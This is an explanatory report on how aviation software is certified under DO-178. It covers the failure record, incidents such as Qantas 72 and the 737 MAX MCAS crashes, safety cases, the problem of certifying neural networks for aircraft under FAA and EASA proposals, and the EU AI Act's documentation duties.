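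The record did include less serious accidents and incidents. According to Rushby, essentially all the known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements and none from programming errors. He had to rely on investigators' reports and anecdotes because companies do not publish their internal data. A coding mistake that never caused trouble in flight would therefore not appear in his evidence. His finding fits the 1999 survey, in which requirements made up nearly half of the causes respondents named for serious errors in service.

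This is roughly the pattern to expect if DO-178 does only what it was designed to do. Its checks compare the code with the requirements much more thoroughly than they compare the requirements with what the aircraft needs. Developers must show that the software requirements agree with the system requirements, but Rushby suspected that faults were still getting in at that step.

### The chance that Level A software is perfect

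Rushby examined whether a record without crashes shows that Level A software meets the target for catastrophic failures, which is about one in a billion flight hours. He used the idea of a perfect program, one that will never cause a safety failure however long people use it. A program can be correct, meaning that it does what its written requirements specify, without being perfect. For example, if the requirements specify an altitude callout at 500 feet when it should come at 400, a program that reliably announces 500 is correct but imperfect.

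Nobody can be sure that a program is perfect, but engineers can estimate how likely it is. Since a perfect program never fails, every failure must come from an imperfect one:

```
chance of failure  ≤  chance the software is imperfect
                      x  chance it fails if it is imperfect
```

Industries differ in which of these two chances they try to reduce:

| | Chance the software is imperfect | Chance it fails if imperfect | Limit on the chance of failure |
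|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear protection systems | 1 (assumed) | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The same, with some credit for careful development | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| Aircraft, as regulators treat Level A | 1 in 1 billion | 1 (assumed) | 1 in 1 billion |
| Aircraft, on Rushby's estimate | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10 million |

Nuclear regulators assume that software has faults and require extensive random testing to show that it seldom fails when needed. If they gave developers some credit for careful work, much cheaper testing would provide the same assurance. Aviation regulators assume that imperfect software will fail, so all the assurance has to come from making it perfect.

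Rushby doubted that DO-178B makes all but one in a billion Level A programs perfect. Software had played a part in one accident with serious injuries and in several incidents, and the programs involved had flown for far less than a billion hours. He therefore put the failure rate of recent software at perhaps one in 10 million hours, or worse. Manufacturers also test complete systems and aircraft on a massive scale, although they claim no credit for this under DO-178B. He thought it plausible that this testing alone keeps an imperfect program's chance of failure below 1 in 1,000. Dividing one figure by the other gives the chance of imperfection:

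```
(1 in 10 million)  /  (1 in 1,000)  =  1 in 10,000
```

That would still be an achievement, but it is 100,000 times worse than one in a billion.

The estimate depends heavily on the guess about testing, and a more optimistic guess makes DO-178B look worse. If an imperfect program fails only once in 100,000 hours, the same overall failure rate means that 1 program in 100 is imperfect. Rushby's sketch also treats failures per hour and failures per use as interchangeable, a shortcut he acknowledges.

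Even an estimate of 1 flawed program in 10,000 may be too low. The reports he cites describe at least three flawed programs, on a Boeing 777, an Airbus A330 and an Airbus A340. If all three counted as Level A, a rate of 1 in 10,000 would imply about 30,000 Level A programs, and airliners had probably carried far fewer than that.

### A failed sensor on a Boeing 777, 2005

On August 1, 2005, a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 was climbing through 38,000 feet after leaving Perth when the crew saw a low-airspeed warning. The display then showed the aircraft approaching its maximum speed and its stalling speed at the same time. The nose rose, the aircraft climbed to about 41,000 feet, and its indicated airspeed fell from 270 to 158 knots. The captain disconnected the autopilot and returned to Perth, where the aircraft landed safely.

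The Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB) traced the upset to a unit that measures the aircraft's motion with six accelerometers. ATSB's *In-flight upset event, 240 km north-west of Perth, WA* (2007) gives this sequence:

1. In June 2001, accelerometer 5 failed and began to produce false high readings. The unit stopped using it.
2. Someone switched the aircraft's power off and on again, as happens routinely. When the unit restarted, its software did not check the memory that held a record of the failure.
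3. In August 2005, accelerometer 6 failed. The software excluded it but started using accelerometer 5 again, and sent the false readings to the flight controls.

The error was in every version of the software. Other functions happened to suppress its effect in an early version, but a revision in December 1998, meant to make the unit easier to repair, exposed it again. The manufacturers had tested all the unit's navigation features before certification, but had never tried a high-reading failure, a restart and a second failure in that order.

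The ATSB called this a software error but did not say whether the code had departed from a written requirement. If a requirement prohibited the unit from ever using a failed accelerometer, the code violated it, and the case is an exception to Rushby's rule. If the requirements did not mention restarts, the code may have met all of them. The investigators found that certification depended on testing against the original requirements, and that those tests did not include the conditions of this flight. This suggests that the fault lay in the requirements but does not prove it.

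A safeguard in the 777's main flight computer made the upset less severe. The computer compared the unit's readings with those of a backup and limited the effect of extreme values. Boeing kept this safeguard even though analysis during development had indicated that the false readings it guarded against could not occur.

Redundancy also helped hide the problem. The unit could work without accelerometer 5, so the aircraft kept flying for four years after the failure. A maintenance computer logged an internal fault, but no rule required the airline to replace the unit until a more serious message appeared. Johnson and Holloway, in *The Dangers of Failure Masking in Fault-Tolerant Software*, use the incident to warn that fault-tolerant designs can hide failures in this way.

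### Qantas flight 72, 2008

The accident with serious injuries on Rushby's list involved a Qantas Airbus A330 cruising at 37,000 feet toward Perth on October 7, 2008. The flight computers suddenly pushed the nose down for less than two seconds, throwing almost everyone who was not strapped in against the ceiling. Of the 315 people on board, at least 119 were hurt, 12 of them seriously.

According to ATSB's *In-flight upset* (2011), one of three sensor units had begun sending brief, false spikes in its data, including in the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. The flight computers normally averaged the values from units 1 and 2, using unit 3 as a check. If unit 1 or 2 suddenly disagreed with the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a remembered value for 1.2 seconds. This worked well against a single spike, but a second spike 1.2 seconds after the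 first could get through.

ATSB described this as a design limitation. The weakness was in the method Airbus had specified for handling bad data, and the investigators did not report that the code departed from it. Airbus had reviewed the design, assessed its safety, and run tests and simulations without fully considering frequent spikes from one unit. It had already redesigned the method once, after finding a different problem with the first version, according to *A333, en-route, West of Learmonth Australia, 2008*, a summary that quotes the investigation.

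The investigators classified the failure as hazardous rather than catastrophic, because they thought it very unlikely that the flaw could have led to anything worse. They knew of one such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and the similar A340:

```
1 / 28 million hours   =  about 0.36 per 10 million hours
Limit for this hazard  =  1 per 10 million hours
```

So the software had injured more than 100 people while staying within the probability the rules allow. But a rate estimated from one event is unreliable, and the true rate could be several times higher.

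The software on both aircraft was older than DO-178B. Airbus developed the A330's flight controls in 1991 and 1992, and the 777 unit's developers followed DO-178A and some of the changes then being prepared for DO-178B. The two cases are therefore better evidence of the limits of testing against requirements, which every edition relies on, than of what DO-178B added. Rushby, however, found some of the flaws in other incident reports so bad that he wondered how the software could have passed DO-178B. His main example is a 2005 incident on an A340 flying from Hong Kong to London.

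### The Boeing 737 MAX, 2018 and 2019

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed within five months, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and one by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019, killing 346 people in total. Al Jazeera's *Airbus issues major A320 recall after flight control incident* (2025) repeats the usual explanation, "poorly designed flight control software". The design was at fault because the software did what Boeing had specified, and the specification was dangerous. The investigations did not find that the code had departed from its requirements.

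The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted farther forward, which changed how it handled at a high angle of attack. Boeing added a function called MCAS to compensate. When the angle became too high, MCAS pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabilizer, the small wing at the tail. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors. On both flights that sensor's reading was far too high (by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight), and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

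Boeing originally designed MCAS only for unusual maneuvers at high speed, and it could move the stabilizer at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit there to 2.5 degrees.

Boeing's engineers classified an unwanted activation of MCAS, the 737 MAX's automatic stabilizer control, during normal flight as a major hazard, the same category as a false terrain warning. They reasoned that pilots would notice the stabilizer moving and stop it with the controls they already had. In September 2019, the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported that Boeing had tested unwanted activations in a simulator without simulating the sensor failure that would cause one. A false angle-of-attack reading also sets off a stall warning that shakes the control column, along with alerts about airspeed and altitude, so the crews of the two flights that crashed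 had to handle several problems at once, which Boeing's test pilots did not.

The classification also affected how closely anyone examined the design. Indonesia's investigators noted that a hazard classified as major did not require the detailed failure analyses that might have exposed the reliance on one sensor. If Boeing had classified the hazard as catastrophic, the design would have been unacceptable, because the regulations do not allow a single failure to cause a catastrophe.

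Boeing had some evidence that the classification was too low. According to a House committee's 2020 report, a Boeing test pilot took more than 10 seconds to respond to an unwanted activation in a 2012 simulator session and described the result as catastrophic. FAA guidance allowed manufacturers to assume that pilots would respond within four seconds.

Designees inside Boeing did much of the official review, examining the company's work on the FAA's behalf. The Transportation Department's inspector general found that FAA flight-test staff knew about the 2016 change but key certification engineers did not. An international panel of regulators, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded in 2019 that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to judge independently whether Boeing's plans for certifying it were adequate.

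Complete trace links would not have exposed this. An inspector could have traced the command to move the stabilizer back to a requirement and forward to a test that passed. A higher software level would have required more evidence that the code met its requirements, but it already met them. When Boeing redesigned MCAS, it changed the requirements. The new version compares both sensors, does nothing if they disagree by more than a set amount, and moves the stabilizer only once each time the angle becomes too high.

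After the Lion Air crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nobody fixed the problem, compared with the regulations' goal of none.

By Rushby's own definition of perfection, the MAX's MCAS software was imperfect, and two airliners crashed because of it. Someone who counts only programming errors could still say that the record he described in 2011 remains clean.

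### The Airbus A320 problem of 2025

On October 30, 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 flying from Cancún to Newark pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, according to the NTSB account republished on the independent website NTSB Reports (2025). France's accident investigators, the BEA, write in *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue* that the movement lasted four or five seconds and probably happened as control switched from one elevator and aileron computer to another. These computers move the tail and wing surfaces that control pitch and roll.

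Airbus concluded that a recent software version, L104, was vulnerable to radiation when it ran on one type of this computer. Airbus' *Alert Operators Transmission* (2025) warned that, in the worst case, the tail surfaces could move without a command and overstress the aircraft's structure. On November 28, European and US regulators ordered airlines to return to the previous version, and the European order banned passenger flights until they had done so. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that the order temporarily grounded half of the world's A320-family fleet, and that Airbus had intended L104 to protect against loss of control.

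Radiation can affect a computer when a single fast particle strikes a chip and changes a stored 1 to a 0, or the reverse. If the altitude callout kept its threshold in memory as a binary number, one change could do this:

```
Before:  0000 0001 1111 0100  =  500 feet
After:   0000 0000 1111 0100  =  244 feet
```

The source code would still contain 500, and every trace link would still be right, but the aircraft would announce "Five Hundred" at 244 feet.

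Engineers have long known how to defend against this. *Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains that the main protection is to have several computers do the same calculation and outvote one that goes wrong. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, also worked on the landing gear software of the Airbus A380. EASA required protection in that software as well, so his team stored three copies of each critical value and used the two good ones to repair a damaged one. DO-178C's supporting document discusses such methods, but the tests that DO-178 requires will check for them only if a written requirement calls for them.

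Nobody has established whether the L104 code departed from its requirements. Daniels suspects that the update added a function that the other computers did not cross-check and that lacked enough protection of its own, but he calls this a guess. If he is right, the fault was in the requirements or the design. Thales, which makes the computer, told Reuters that it met Airbus's specifications and that another party was responsible for the software behind the function in question, according to Al Jazeera. A supplier can meet its specification even if nobody has checked that the specification covers radiation.

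Even the particle strike is unproven. Airbus's alert mentioned solar flares, but *Single event upset*, from the space-weather center SIDC, reports that no solar proton storm was in progress in late October and that most experts consider a cosmic ray from beyond the solar system more likely. The NTSB's preliminary report, which AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025* dates to January 29, 2026, describes the software's design only as a possible contributing factor. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026) replaced the emergency order in July and described the computer's malfunction just as cautiously.

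### Whether DO-178 deserves the credit

Even with these cases, airline software has a good record for the number of hours it flies. Graydon and Holloway, in *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, are unconvinced by the argument that DO-178 deserves the credit, although one researcher has written that standards of this kind have dramatically lowered accident rates. Companies that follow the standard may also be the ones whose engineers take the most care, and that care could explain both the compliance and the safety.

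They add that nobody has measured even the correlation. Many systems have not flown long enough to show how often very rare failures occur. Developers have used several editions of the standard, and some assessors are said to be more lenient than others, so two programs with the same approval may have received different scrutiny. A standard that worked for the simpler aircraft of the past might also work less well for more complex and connected ones.

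Rushby thinks that DO-178B is probably effective, but he lists other things that could explain much of the record:

- **Accident investigation.** Investigators examine every accident and incident thoroughly, and regulators use what they learn to revise the rules.
- **Slow change.** Passenger aircraft are much alike, and new generations arrive 10 or 20 years apart, so the industry has time to learn from one before it builds the next.
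- **Safety culture.** A few experienced companies do most of the work, and aircraft manufacturers have traditionally supervised their suppliers closely.

The accidents and incidents since 2005 support the first explanation to some extent. Within a month of the upset near Perth, the FAA ordered 777 operators to install an older, safer version of the software, and Airbus redesigned the A330's method for handling angle-of-attack data. But investigation can only prevent a repetition, and a lot of damage can occur before a correction, as it did with the MAX. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying after the Lion Air crash while Boeing worked on a fix.

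The MAX is also a problem for the argument that culture matters more than the standard. Boeing had as much experience as any company in the world, and its own staff had seen evidence that pilots might respond too slowly. In 2011 Rushby was more worried that manufacturers were sending software work to companies in countries without a tradition of aviation safety, where the designees were outside consultants who might know less about the product. If culture mattered more, failures should have become more common as this work moved. But the investigators' findings on the MAX point to decisions about hazards and pilots that Boeing made at home.

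Safety culture and DO-178 also overlap as explanations. A demanding standard may teach developers good habits and keep careless companies out of the business. It also gives regulators grounds to refuse approval, which can push a manufacturer toward a safer design even if individual objectives do little on their own. Several participants in a 2014 workshop that Graydon and Holloway organized expected the best teams to go on building acceptably safe software without any standard. If they were right, DO-178 makes a difference at weaker companies, and that difference is hard to detect in an accident record that combines all companies.

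Rushby cites a historical trend of flight software doubling in size every two years. If the number of faults per line stays the same, failures should double at the same rate. Safety improvements elsewhere, such as terrain warnings, may still outweigh the added risk.

### Safety cases and the Nimrod

DO-178 does not set out the argument behind its objectives, so it is hard to tell whether that argument fits a new kind of system. *Software for Dependable Systems*, a 2007 National Research Council report, recommended that developers make their own argument for each system. They would state what the system must achieve in the real world, what they assume about its users and equipment, and why the evidence shows that it will succeed, so that someone outside the project could check the reasoning. Many safety engineers call such a document a safety case.

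For the altitude callout, the central claim might be that the crew hears "Five Hundred" on every descent through that height. The 600-foot rule contradicts this claim, whether or not someone has linked the rule to R12. In a safety case for MCAS, Boeing would have had to claim that one false sensor reading could not cause a crash, and support this by assuming that pilots would respond in a few seconds. A critic could have attacked that assumption directly. But Boeing's hazard assessment already relied on it, so writing it down would have helped only if an independent reader had seen it together with the 2012 simulator result and the 2016 change.

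Rushby sees advantages in both safety cases and standards. A safety case can fit an unusual system better than a general standard does, and it may cost less because developers can leave out work that contributes nothing. With a standard, developers only have to show that they produced the required evidence, so nobody may notice that it is inadequate for their system. But a standard reflects the experience of many people who argued over it for years. Someone writing a single safety case may have no such support, and may be reasoning about something new.

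In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod, a patrol aircraft based on the Comet airliner of the 1950s, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refueling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. BAE Systems had completed a safety case for the aircraft the year before, but an independent review by the lawyer Charles Haddon-Cave found it worthless, as Rushby notes. Fuel had probably leaked onto a very hot air pipe, a danger that a competent safety case should have caught. The people who prepared the case had generally assumed that the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for so long, and they treated the work as paperwork to confirm this. About 40 percent of the hazards in the case were still marked as open.

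The Nimrod review bears on the choice between standards and safety cases, although the fire was not a software failure. People can complete a safety case as mechanically as a trace table, and a persuasive document can discourage readers from looking further. The Nimrod's safety case rested on the assumption that a long record proves safety, and Graydon and Holloway criticize the same assumption in the usual defense of DO-178.

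Rushby proposed another safeguard that depends less on anyone's argument. A small, separate program would monitor the aircraft for violations of basic safety requirements and raise an alarm, and other systems would then ignore the faulty output. The crew would then lose a function instead of having it do the wrong thing. Because the monitor is simple, it has a better chance of being perfect. Suppose the main software misbehaves once in 10 million hours and the monitor has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being imperfect:

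```
(1 in 10 million)  x  (1 in 1,000)  =  1 in 10 billion
```

Rushby and the statistician Bev Littlewood showed that, under suitable conditions, engineers can multiply the two figures in this way. But a monitor can raise false alarms, and someone still has to choose the right requirement for it to enforce. A monitor that checked only whether MCAS obeyed its specification would have raised no alarm on either flight.

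## Neural networks in aircraft, where the chain from requirement to code breaks

Tracing aircraft software depends on people writing down what each piece of code should do, and nobody does this for a neural network. Engineers choose a general formula with many adjustable numbers, and a training program sets them by comparing the formula's answers with the right ones on a large set of examples. Aviation companies want networks mainly for tasks that are hard to specify step by step. *Finding Common Ground For Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, 2025) mentions perception in poor visibility and the prediction of the best flight path.

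### A network of 2,290 numbers

*Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical system that keeps an aircraft in the middle of the runway after touchdown. Employees of GE companies wrote the study for the FAA, which has not adopted it as policy. A camera photographs the runway, and a neural network computes the aircraft's distance from the center line and the angle between its nose and that line. The flight management system uses these two numbers to steer. A steering error could be catastrophic, so the study assumes Level A.

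The network's creators cropped out the sky and reduced each photo to 8 by 16 gray pixels, so the input is 128 brightness values. These feed three layers of 16, 8 and 8 neurons, and the last layer feeds the two outputs. A neuron is a small calculation. It multiplies each incoming value by a number called a weight, adds up the results and one more number, called a bias, and in the usual design replaces a negative total with zero. The weights and biases add up like this:

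```
128 x 16 + 16  =  2,064
 16 x  8 +  8  =    136
  8 x  8 +  8  =     72
  8 x  2 +  2  =     18
Total          =  2,290
```

In Ada, the heart of the program that runs the network could be this short:

```
for Layer in 1 .. 4 loop
   for J in 1 .. Size (Layer) loop
      Sum := Bias (Layer, J);
      for I in 1 .. Size (Layer - 1) loop
         Sum := Sum + Weight (Layer, J, I) * Value (Layer - 1, I);
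      end loop;
      if Sum < 0.0 and Layer < 4 then
         Sum := 0.0;
      end if;
      Value (Layer, J) := Sum;
   end loop;
end loop;
```

`Value` starts as the 128 pixels and ends as the two answers. A developer could write low-level requirements for this program, such as "replace a negative total with zero in every layer but the last", and link each one to its line of code. The code would be readable and traceable, even though nothing in it describes a runway.

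Everything the network has learned about runways is in its weights and biases. The training program ran the network through 179,327 simulated photos 200 times, adjusting these numbers to reduce the error. Suppose one weight ended up as 0.37. The developer can record which photos and which training run produced it, but can't trace it to a written requirement. The only reason for the value is that it worked well with the other 2,289 numbers.

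The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, describes the usual links between levels of requirements as "broken" for such systems. A designer cannot derive low-level requirements that describe the network, or show that they add up to the requirement above them. The rest of the chain holds, because the FAA treats the job of running a finished model on a computer as "entirely traditional":

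| Link | Altitude callout | Runway network |
|---|---|---|
| High-level to low-level requirements | A reviewer can see that L1 and L2 together do what R12 asks | Nobody can see from 2,290 numbers that they give the right angle |
| Low-level requirements to source code | The `if` statement matches L2 | The loops match the formula and the list of numbers |
| Source code to object code | Engineers can check what the compiler added | The same |

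### Full coverage from a single photo

Structural coverage is supposed to reveal behavior that nobody declared, but here even MC/DC is easy to satisfy. The network's program has one decision, with two conditions, and runs it 34 times per photo, once for each neuron and output. Three cases are enough:

| Case | Total is negative | Layer is before the last | Replace with zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| A neuron with a negative total | True | True | Yes |
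| A neuron with a positive total | False | True | No |
| An output with a negative total | True | False | No |

The first two rows differ only in the first condition, and the first and third differ only in the second. Most photos produce neurons of both kinds. If positions left of the center line count as negative, one photo taken from the left can therefore satisfy MC/DC for the entire program.

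Suppose someone had swapped left and right in the training data. The code would be identical and a single photo would still give full coverage, but the aircraft would steer off the runway. A test written from the requirements would catch such a gross error. Coverage is meant to catch what those tests miss, but it can't do that here. The callout's rule about 600 feet had its own line of code, which a coverage report could flag. If the network's position estimate is wrong whenever a shadow crosses the runway, the report has no such line to flag, because the same multiplications run with or without a shadow.

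A programmer could write out each neuron as a separate `if` statement. Full coverage would then require enough photos for each of the 32 neurons to produce both a positive and a negative total. But each combination of zero and nonzero neurons gives the network a different formula for computing position from pixels. There are up to 2³² combinations (about 4.3 billion), although many may never occur.

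Ordinary tests also prove less about a neural network than about conventional code. With heights from 0 to 60,000 feet, the callout has about 3.6 billion possible pairs of readings, but four well-chosen tests provide good evidence because a reviewer can see in the code that nothing changes between 501 and 60,000 feet. Reviewers can't use a network's weights in the same way to determine how it handles images that fall between two tested photos.

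### Proofs about collision avoidance

Proof tools can sometimes fill that gap. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) recounts the best-known early case, in which Katz and colleagues proved exact safety properties of a network for ACAS Xu, a collision avoidance system for drones. The difficulty of such proofs can grow very fast with network size, and the paper puts the practical limit at a few thousand neurons. It proposes statistical certification instead.

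The runway network uses photos shrunk from 32,768 pixels to 128, partly to keep the network simple enough for a proof tool called Marabou to analyze. The shrinking removed most of the detail in the photos.

Collision avoidance was also easier to write proofs about. Its inputs are a few quantities, such as the distance and speed of the other aircraft, so an engineer can state exactly when the system must not call for a sharp turn. Nobody can define which sets of 128 brightness values are photos taken three meters left of the center line. A proof might usefully show that slightly brightening the pixels never moves the answer by more than half a meter, but the answer could still be wrong.

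### Tracing to data instead of code

Regulators therefore propose to replace the broken link with evidence about data and performance. In a paper for a conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) acknowledges that a learned system may be hard to describe fully through the usual flow of requirements. It asks developers to show how they chose and labeled their data, and that the system performs well when used within its declared limits.

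*Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) applies EASA's objectives to a collision avoidance system and derives the network's operating conditions from a description of the whole operation. For the runway network, the developer would first have to list the lighting, weather, runway markings, camera positions and speeds it must handle.

Requirements on the training data come next. In the GE study, the chain looks like this:

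| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | Compute the angle between the aircraft and the runway center line during approach and landing |
| High-level | The network computes this angle when it receives a filtered image |
| Low-level | The training data cover all known, non-malicious variations that can affect the output in foreseeable conditions |
| Flight management system | Announce a failure if all three position inputs disagree for 10 cycles in a row |

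The low-level requirement specifies what data to collect instead of what to code, and it covers only the variations engineers know about. The chain also has two gaps that an ordinary review would probably catch. It sets no accuracy for the angle, and the network's other output, the distance from the center line, does not trace to any requirement on the network. These may just be shortcuts in an illustration, but they show that ordinary review is still useful for the requirements above the point where the chain breaks.

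The developer then links each condition to its data and its test results. Paul and colleagues don't present their figures as a trace table, but they fit into one:

| Lighting | Training photos | Test photos | Error score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morning | 44,786 | 6,588 | 3.2 |
| Afternoon | 44,879 | 6,595 | 3.7 |
| Overcast | 44,544 | 6,561 | 2.7 |
| Night | 45,118 | 6,652 | 15.7 |

The score combines squared errors in distance and angle, so it does not convert directly into meters. But it is four to six times as high at night as in the other conditions, even though night has the most training photos. Networks trained on only one kind of daylight did far worse at night, with scores between 69 and 103. A regulator could use a table like this to ban night landings or require a better network.

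The table covers only the conditions in the photos, which all come from a simulator and show one runway, so it has no rows for snow, rain or another airport. The photos were also all taken from a camera on the right wing, while the proposed aircraft has cameras on the nose and both wings. An average can also hide a few very bad answers, which are the ones that could cause an accident.

### How much unseen photos can prove

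A network can do well on its training photos and badly on others, so engineers need to test it on photos it has never processed. Paul and colleagues want development and qualification kept separate, each with its own data. Otherwise engineers could tune the network, even unintentionally, to pass its final test. This resembles DO-178's rule that someone other than the author must check the work.

Even a perfect result would prove little at Level A. Suppose all 26,396 test photos had produced acceptable answers. A standard rule of thumb divides three by the number of tests to get an upper limit on the failure rate, with 95 percent confidence:

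```
3 / 26,396  =  about 1 in 8,800 photos
```

The target for catastrophic failures is about one per billion flight hours. The rule assumes that each photo is an independent sample of real landings, but photos taken a second apart on the same simulated runway are not. Testing cannot show that conventional software meets the target either, but its developers can also cite a review of every line.

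### Filters, monitors and backups

Finally, the proposal surrounds the network with conventional software that developers can certify under DO-178. In the GE design, a filter in front of each network blocks images unlike the training data. The flight management system then compares the results from three cameras, each with its own network.

The filter is hard to set because blocking too much data can be as dangerous as blocking too little. The study classifies both losing the steering data from all three cameras and receiving dangerously misleading data as catastrophic.

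Comparing the networks will not catch an error they share. If all three learned from similar photos, they might all give the same wrong position in unusual light. The check also takes time. At ten cycles a second, an aircraft rolling at 100 knots would cover about 50 meters before the system announced a failure. The study covers versions with and without a person who can take over. Without one, the announcement helps only if another system responds to it.

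A backup could do that, but if it can guarantee safe behavior, why not use it all the time? The FAA lists this as a question for research. Often the reason is that the backup does less. A simple backup for a drone might just land it at the nearest clear spot, which is safe but useless for deliveries. On a runway just after touchdown, there may be no simple behavior that is always safe.

### Whether this is an adequate substitute

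The GE study bases its case on the Overarching Properties, which the FAA and NASA are considering as an alternative to existing standards. Under these properties, a developer argues that the intended behavior is what people want, that the product has that behavior, and that anything else in the product does no unacceptable harm. The third property, innocuity, serves the same purpose as tracing code back to its requirements in DO-178.

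Paul and colleagues concede that engineers cannot always identify parts of a network and trace them to requirements. They propose listing every way the network could contribute to harm and countering each with a requirement on the network or on the equipment that receives its output. If the list is complete, no part of the network can cause unacceptable harm. But they note that it is hard to prove such a list complete for real-world systems. The FAA calls innocuity the largest challenge for AI.

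The accident record offers some support for the substitute. According to Rushby, the known failures of flight software came from wrong requirements rather than programming errors. Tests on a wide range of realistic photos compare the system with the world more directly than tests written from a requirement do, so they might catch mistakes that DO-178 lets through. On this view, using a network means giving up checks on a part of the chain where conventional software has rarely failed in flight, though those checks may be the reason it rarely failed.

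The original rule helped reveal both missing behavior and behavior nobody asked for. Tracing to data can still reveal what is missing, such as good performance at night, but it is much worse at revealing unrequested behavior. Suppose the simulated runway had a bright patch of pavement left of the center line, and training produced a network that relied on it. The test photos show the same patch, so the network would pass. Every link from conditions to data to results would be complete, and the problem would first appear at an airport without the patch. With ordinary code, a reviewer would find a line about a bright patch and ask what it was for.

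The break in traceability matters little for Level D software, because regulators already rely mostly on tests of overall behavior there. It matters much more at Level A, where using a neural network removes most of the extra evidence that the level is supposed to provide.

### What the authorities have proposed so far

In its roadmap, the FAA suggests working upward in much this way, starting with functions whose failure would be minor (Level D) and allowing more critical ones as experience grows. It says Level D may be enough for small drones, even for systems whose failure could lead to a loss of control. Companies agree on criteria with the agency project by project. In 2024 the FAA thought internationally agreed methods for highly critical systems might be possible in three to five years, but it set no date for its formal guidance. These plans cover networks that stop changing before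 they enter service. The agency gives lower priority to systems that keep learning in flight, since nobody could approve each new version.

EASA's AI levels describe the role of people rather than the danger of a failure. At Level 1, AI assists a person. At Level 2, it takes some decisions and actions under human oversight, and at Level 3, it can operate with little or no human intervention. A Level 1 system could still need Level A software if bad advice could cause a crash. EASA wants the amount of evidence to match the safety risk and how much people rely on the system.

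The agency published guidance for Levels 1 and 2 in March 2024. In June 2026, EASA (2026) proposed extending the guidance to Level 3 and to other techniques, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards instead of labeled examples. It took comments until August 12.

These papers are guidance, and the binding rules are still to come. On November 10, 2025, EASA proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), partly in response to the European Union's AI Act. They cover assurance, human factors and ethics for systems that assist people or work with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reported in September that the comment period had closed in March and that the agency had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular parts of aviation.

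Developers would also need a standard like DO-178 for neural networks. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE set up a joint committee in 2019 to work on one. In its first report, in 2021, the committee concluded that existing standards were not adequate for certifying AI in safety-critical systems (Warwick, *Standards Developers Identify Concerns, Next Steps For Certifying AI*).

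The committee's planned standard has two names, ARP6983 and ED-324. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025) describes the standard's process as a W, or two Vs side by side. In the first V, engineers design the model and validate it. In the second, they implement it on the aircraft's hardware and verify the result, relying heavily on DO-178C and its hardware counterpart, DO-254. According to the paper, regulators will probably accept the standard as a way of complying with the coming European rules.

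EUROCAE opened a draft of the standard for comment in August 2025. The target for publication was then June 2026 (SAE International and EUROCAE, 2025), but EUROCAE has since listed the standard as a draft with a target of December 31, 2026.

Machine learning has already influenced one certified system indirectly. The FAA says that in ACAS X, the latest collision avoidance standards, risk models developed through machine learning replaced rules designed around scenarios. But the equipment looks up its advice in tables that engineers computed in advance, rather than running a neural network.

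The first networks to win approval will probably give warnings rather than steer. Dubois's *EASA Closes In On First AI System Certifications* named runway-overrun alerts as a likely first use, followed by the detection of other aircraft. Daedalean, a company that develops such systems, has tested landing guidance in the cockpit of an Eclipse jet. In a 2025 interview with Scerri, the company's Bas Gouverneur said it had developed a certification method with EASA and the FAA. By late 2026, however, neither agency appeared to have announced approval of a neural network for a safety-related role on a certified passenger aircraft.

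## Rules and proposals that would require legible AI

Aviation authorities can keep a neural network off an aircraft until they accept the evidence for it, but most other AI systems need no approval before use. Lawmakers and researchers have proposed several ways to make such systems easier to follow, and the European Union has made one of them law.

### What the EU's AI Act asks for

The AI Act of 2024 has detailed rules for "high-risk" systems, which include programs that screen job applicants, score borrowers or assist the police. Like DO-178, it lets developers choose their technology but requires records. A developer must document the system's general logic, the main design choices and the reasons for them, the training data and the tests. The system must log events automatically while it runs. It must also be "sufficiently transparent to enable deployers to interpret a system's output".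 Deployers are the organizations that use the system, such as employers.

Suppose an employer has a neural network rank 200 applicants, and it puts one of them 88th. The logs would show when the program ran, and the documentation would show what data the developer trained it on and how accurate it was in tests. An inspector could follow these records from the ranking back to the training data without learning why this applicant came 88th rather than 20th. The transparency duty may not fill that gap, because the act doesn't specify how much transparency is sufficient. A developer could argue that an accuracy figure and a list of known weaknesses are all a careful employer needs.

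For most high-risk uses, developers check their own compliance. Outside bodies assess some biometric systems and AI in products that already needed outside assessment, such as many medical devices. National authorities can demand the documentation, and also the source code if other evidence is not enough to judge compliance. They can order a system off the market, and fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

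These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026, but an amending law, which Cooley dates to July 24, 2026, postponed them. The new dates are December 2, 2027, for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028, for those built into products, according to EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains that lawmakers wanted companies to have technical standards and guidelines before the rules took effect. Unlike aviation regulators, who had DO-178 from the start, the EU legislated before it had a written standard.

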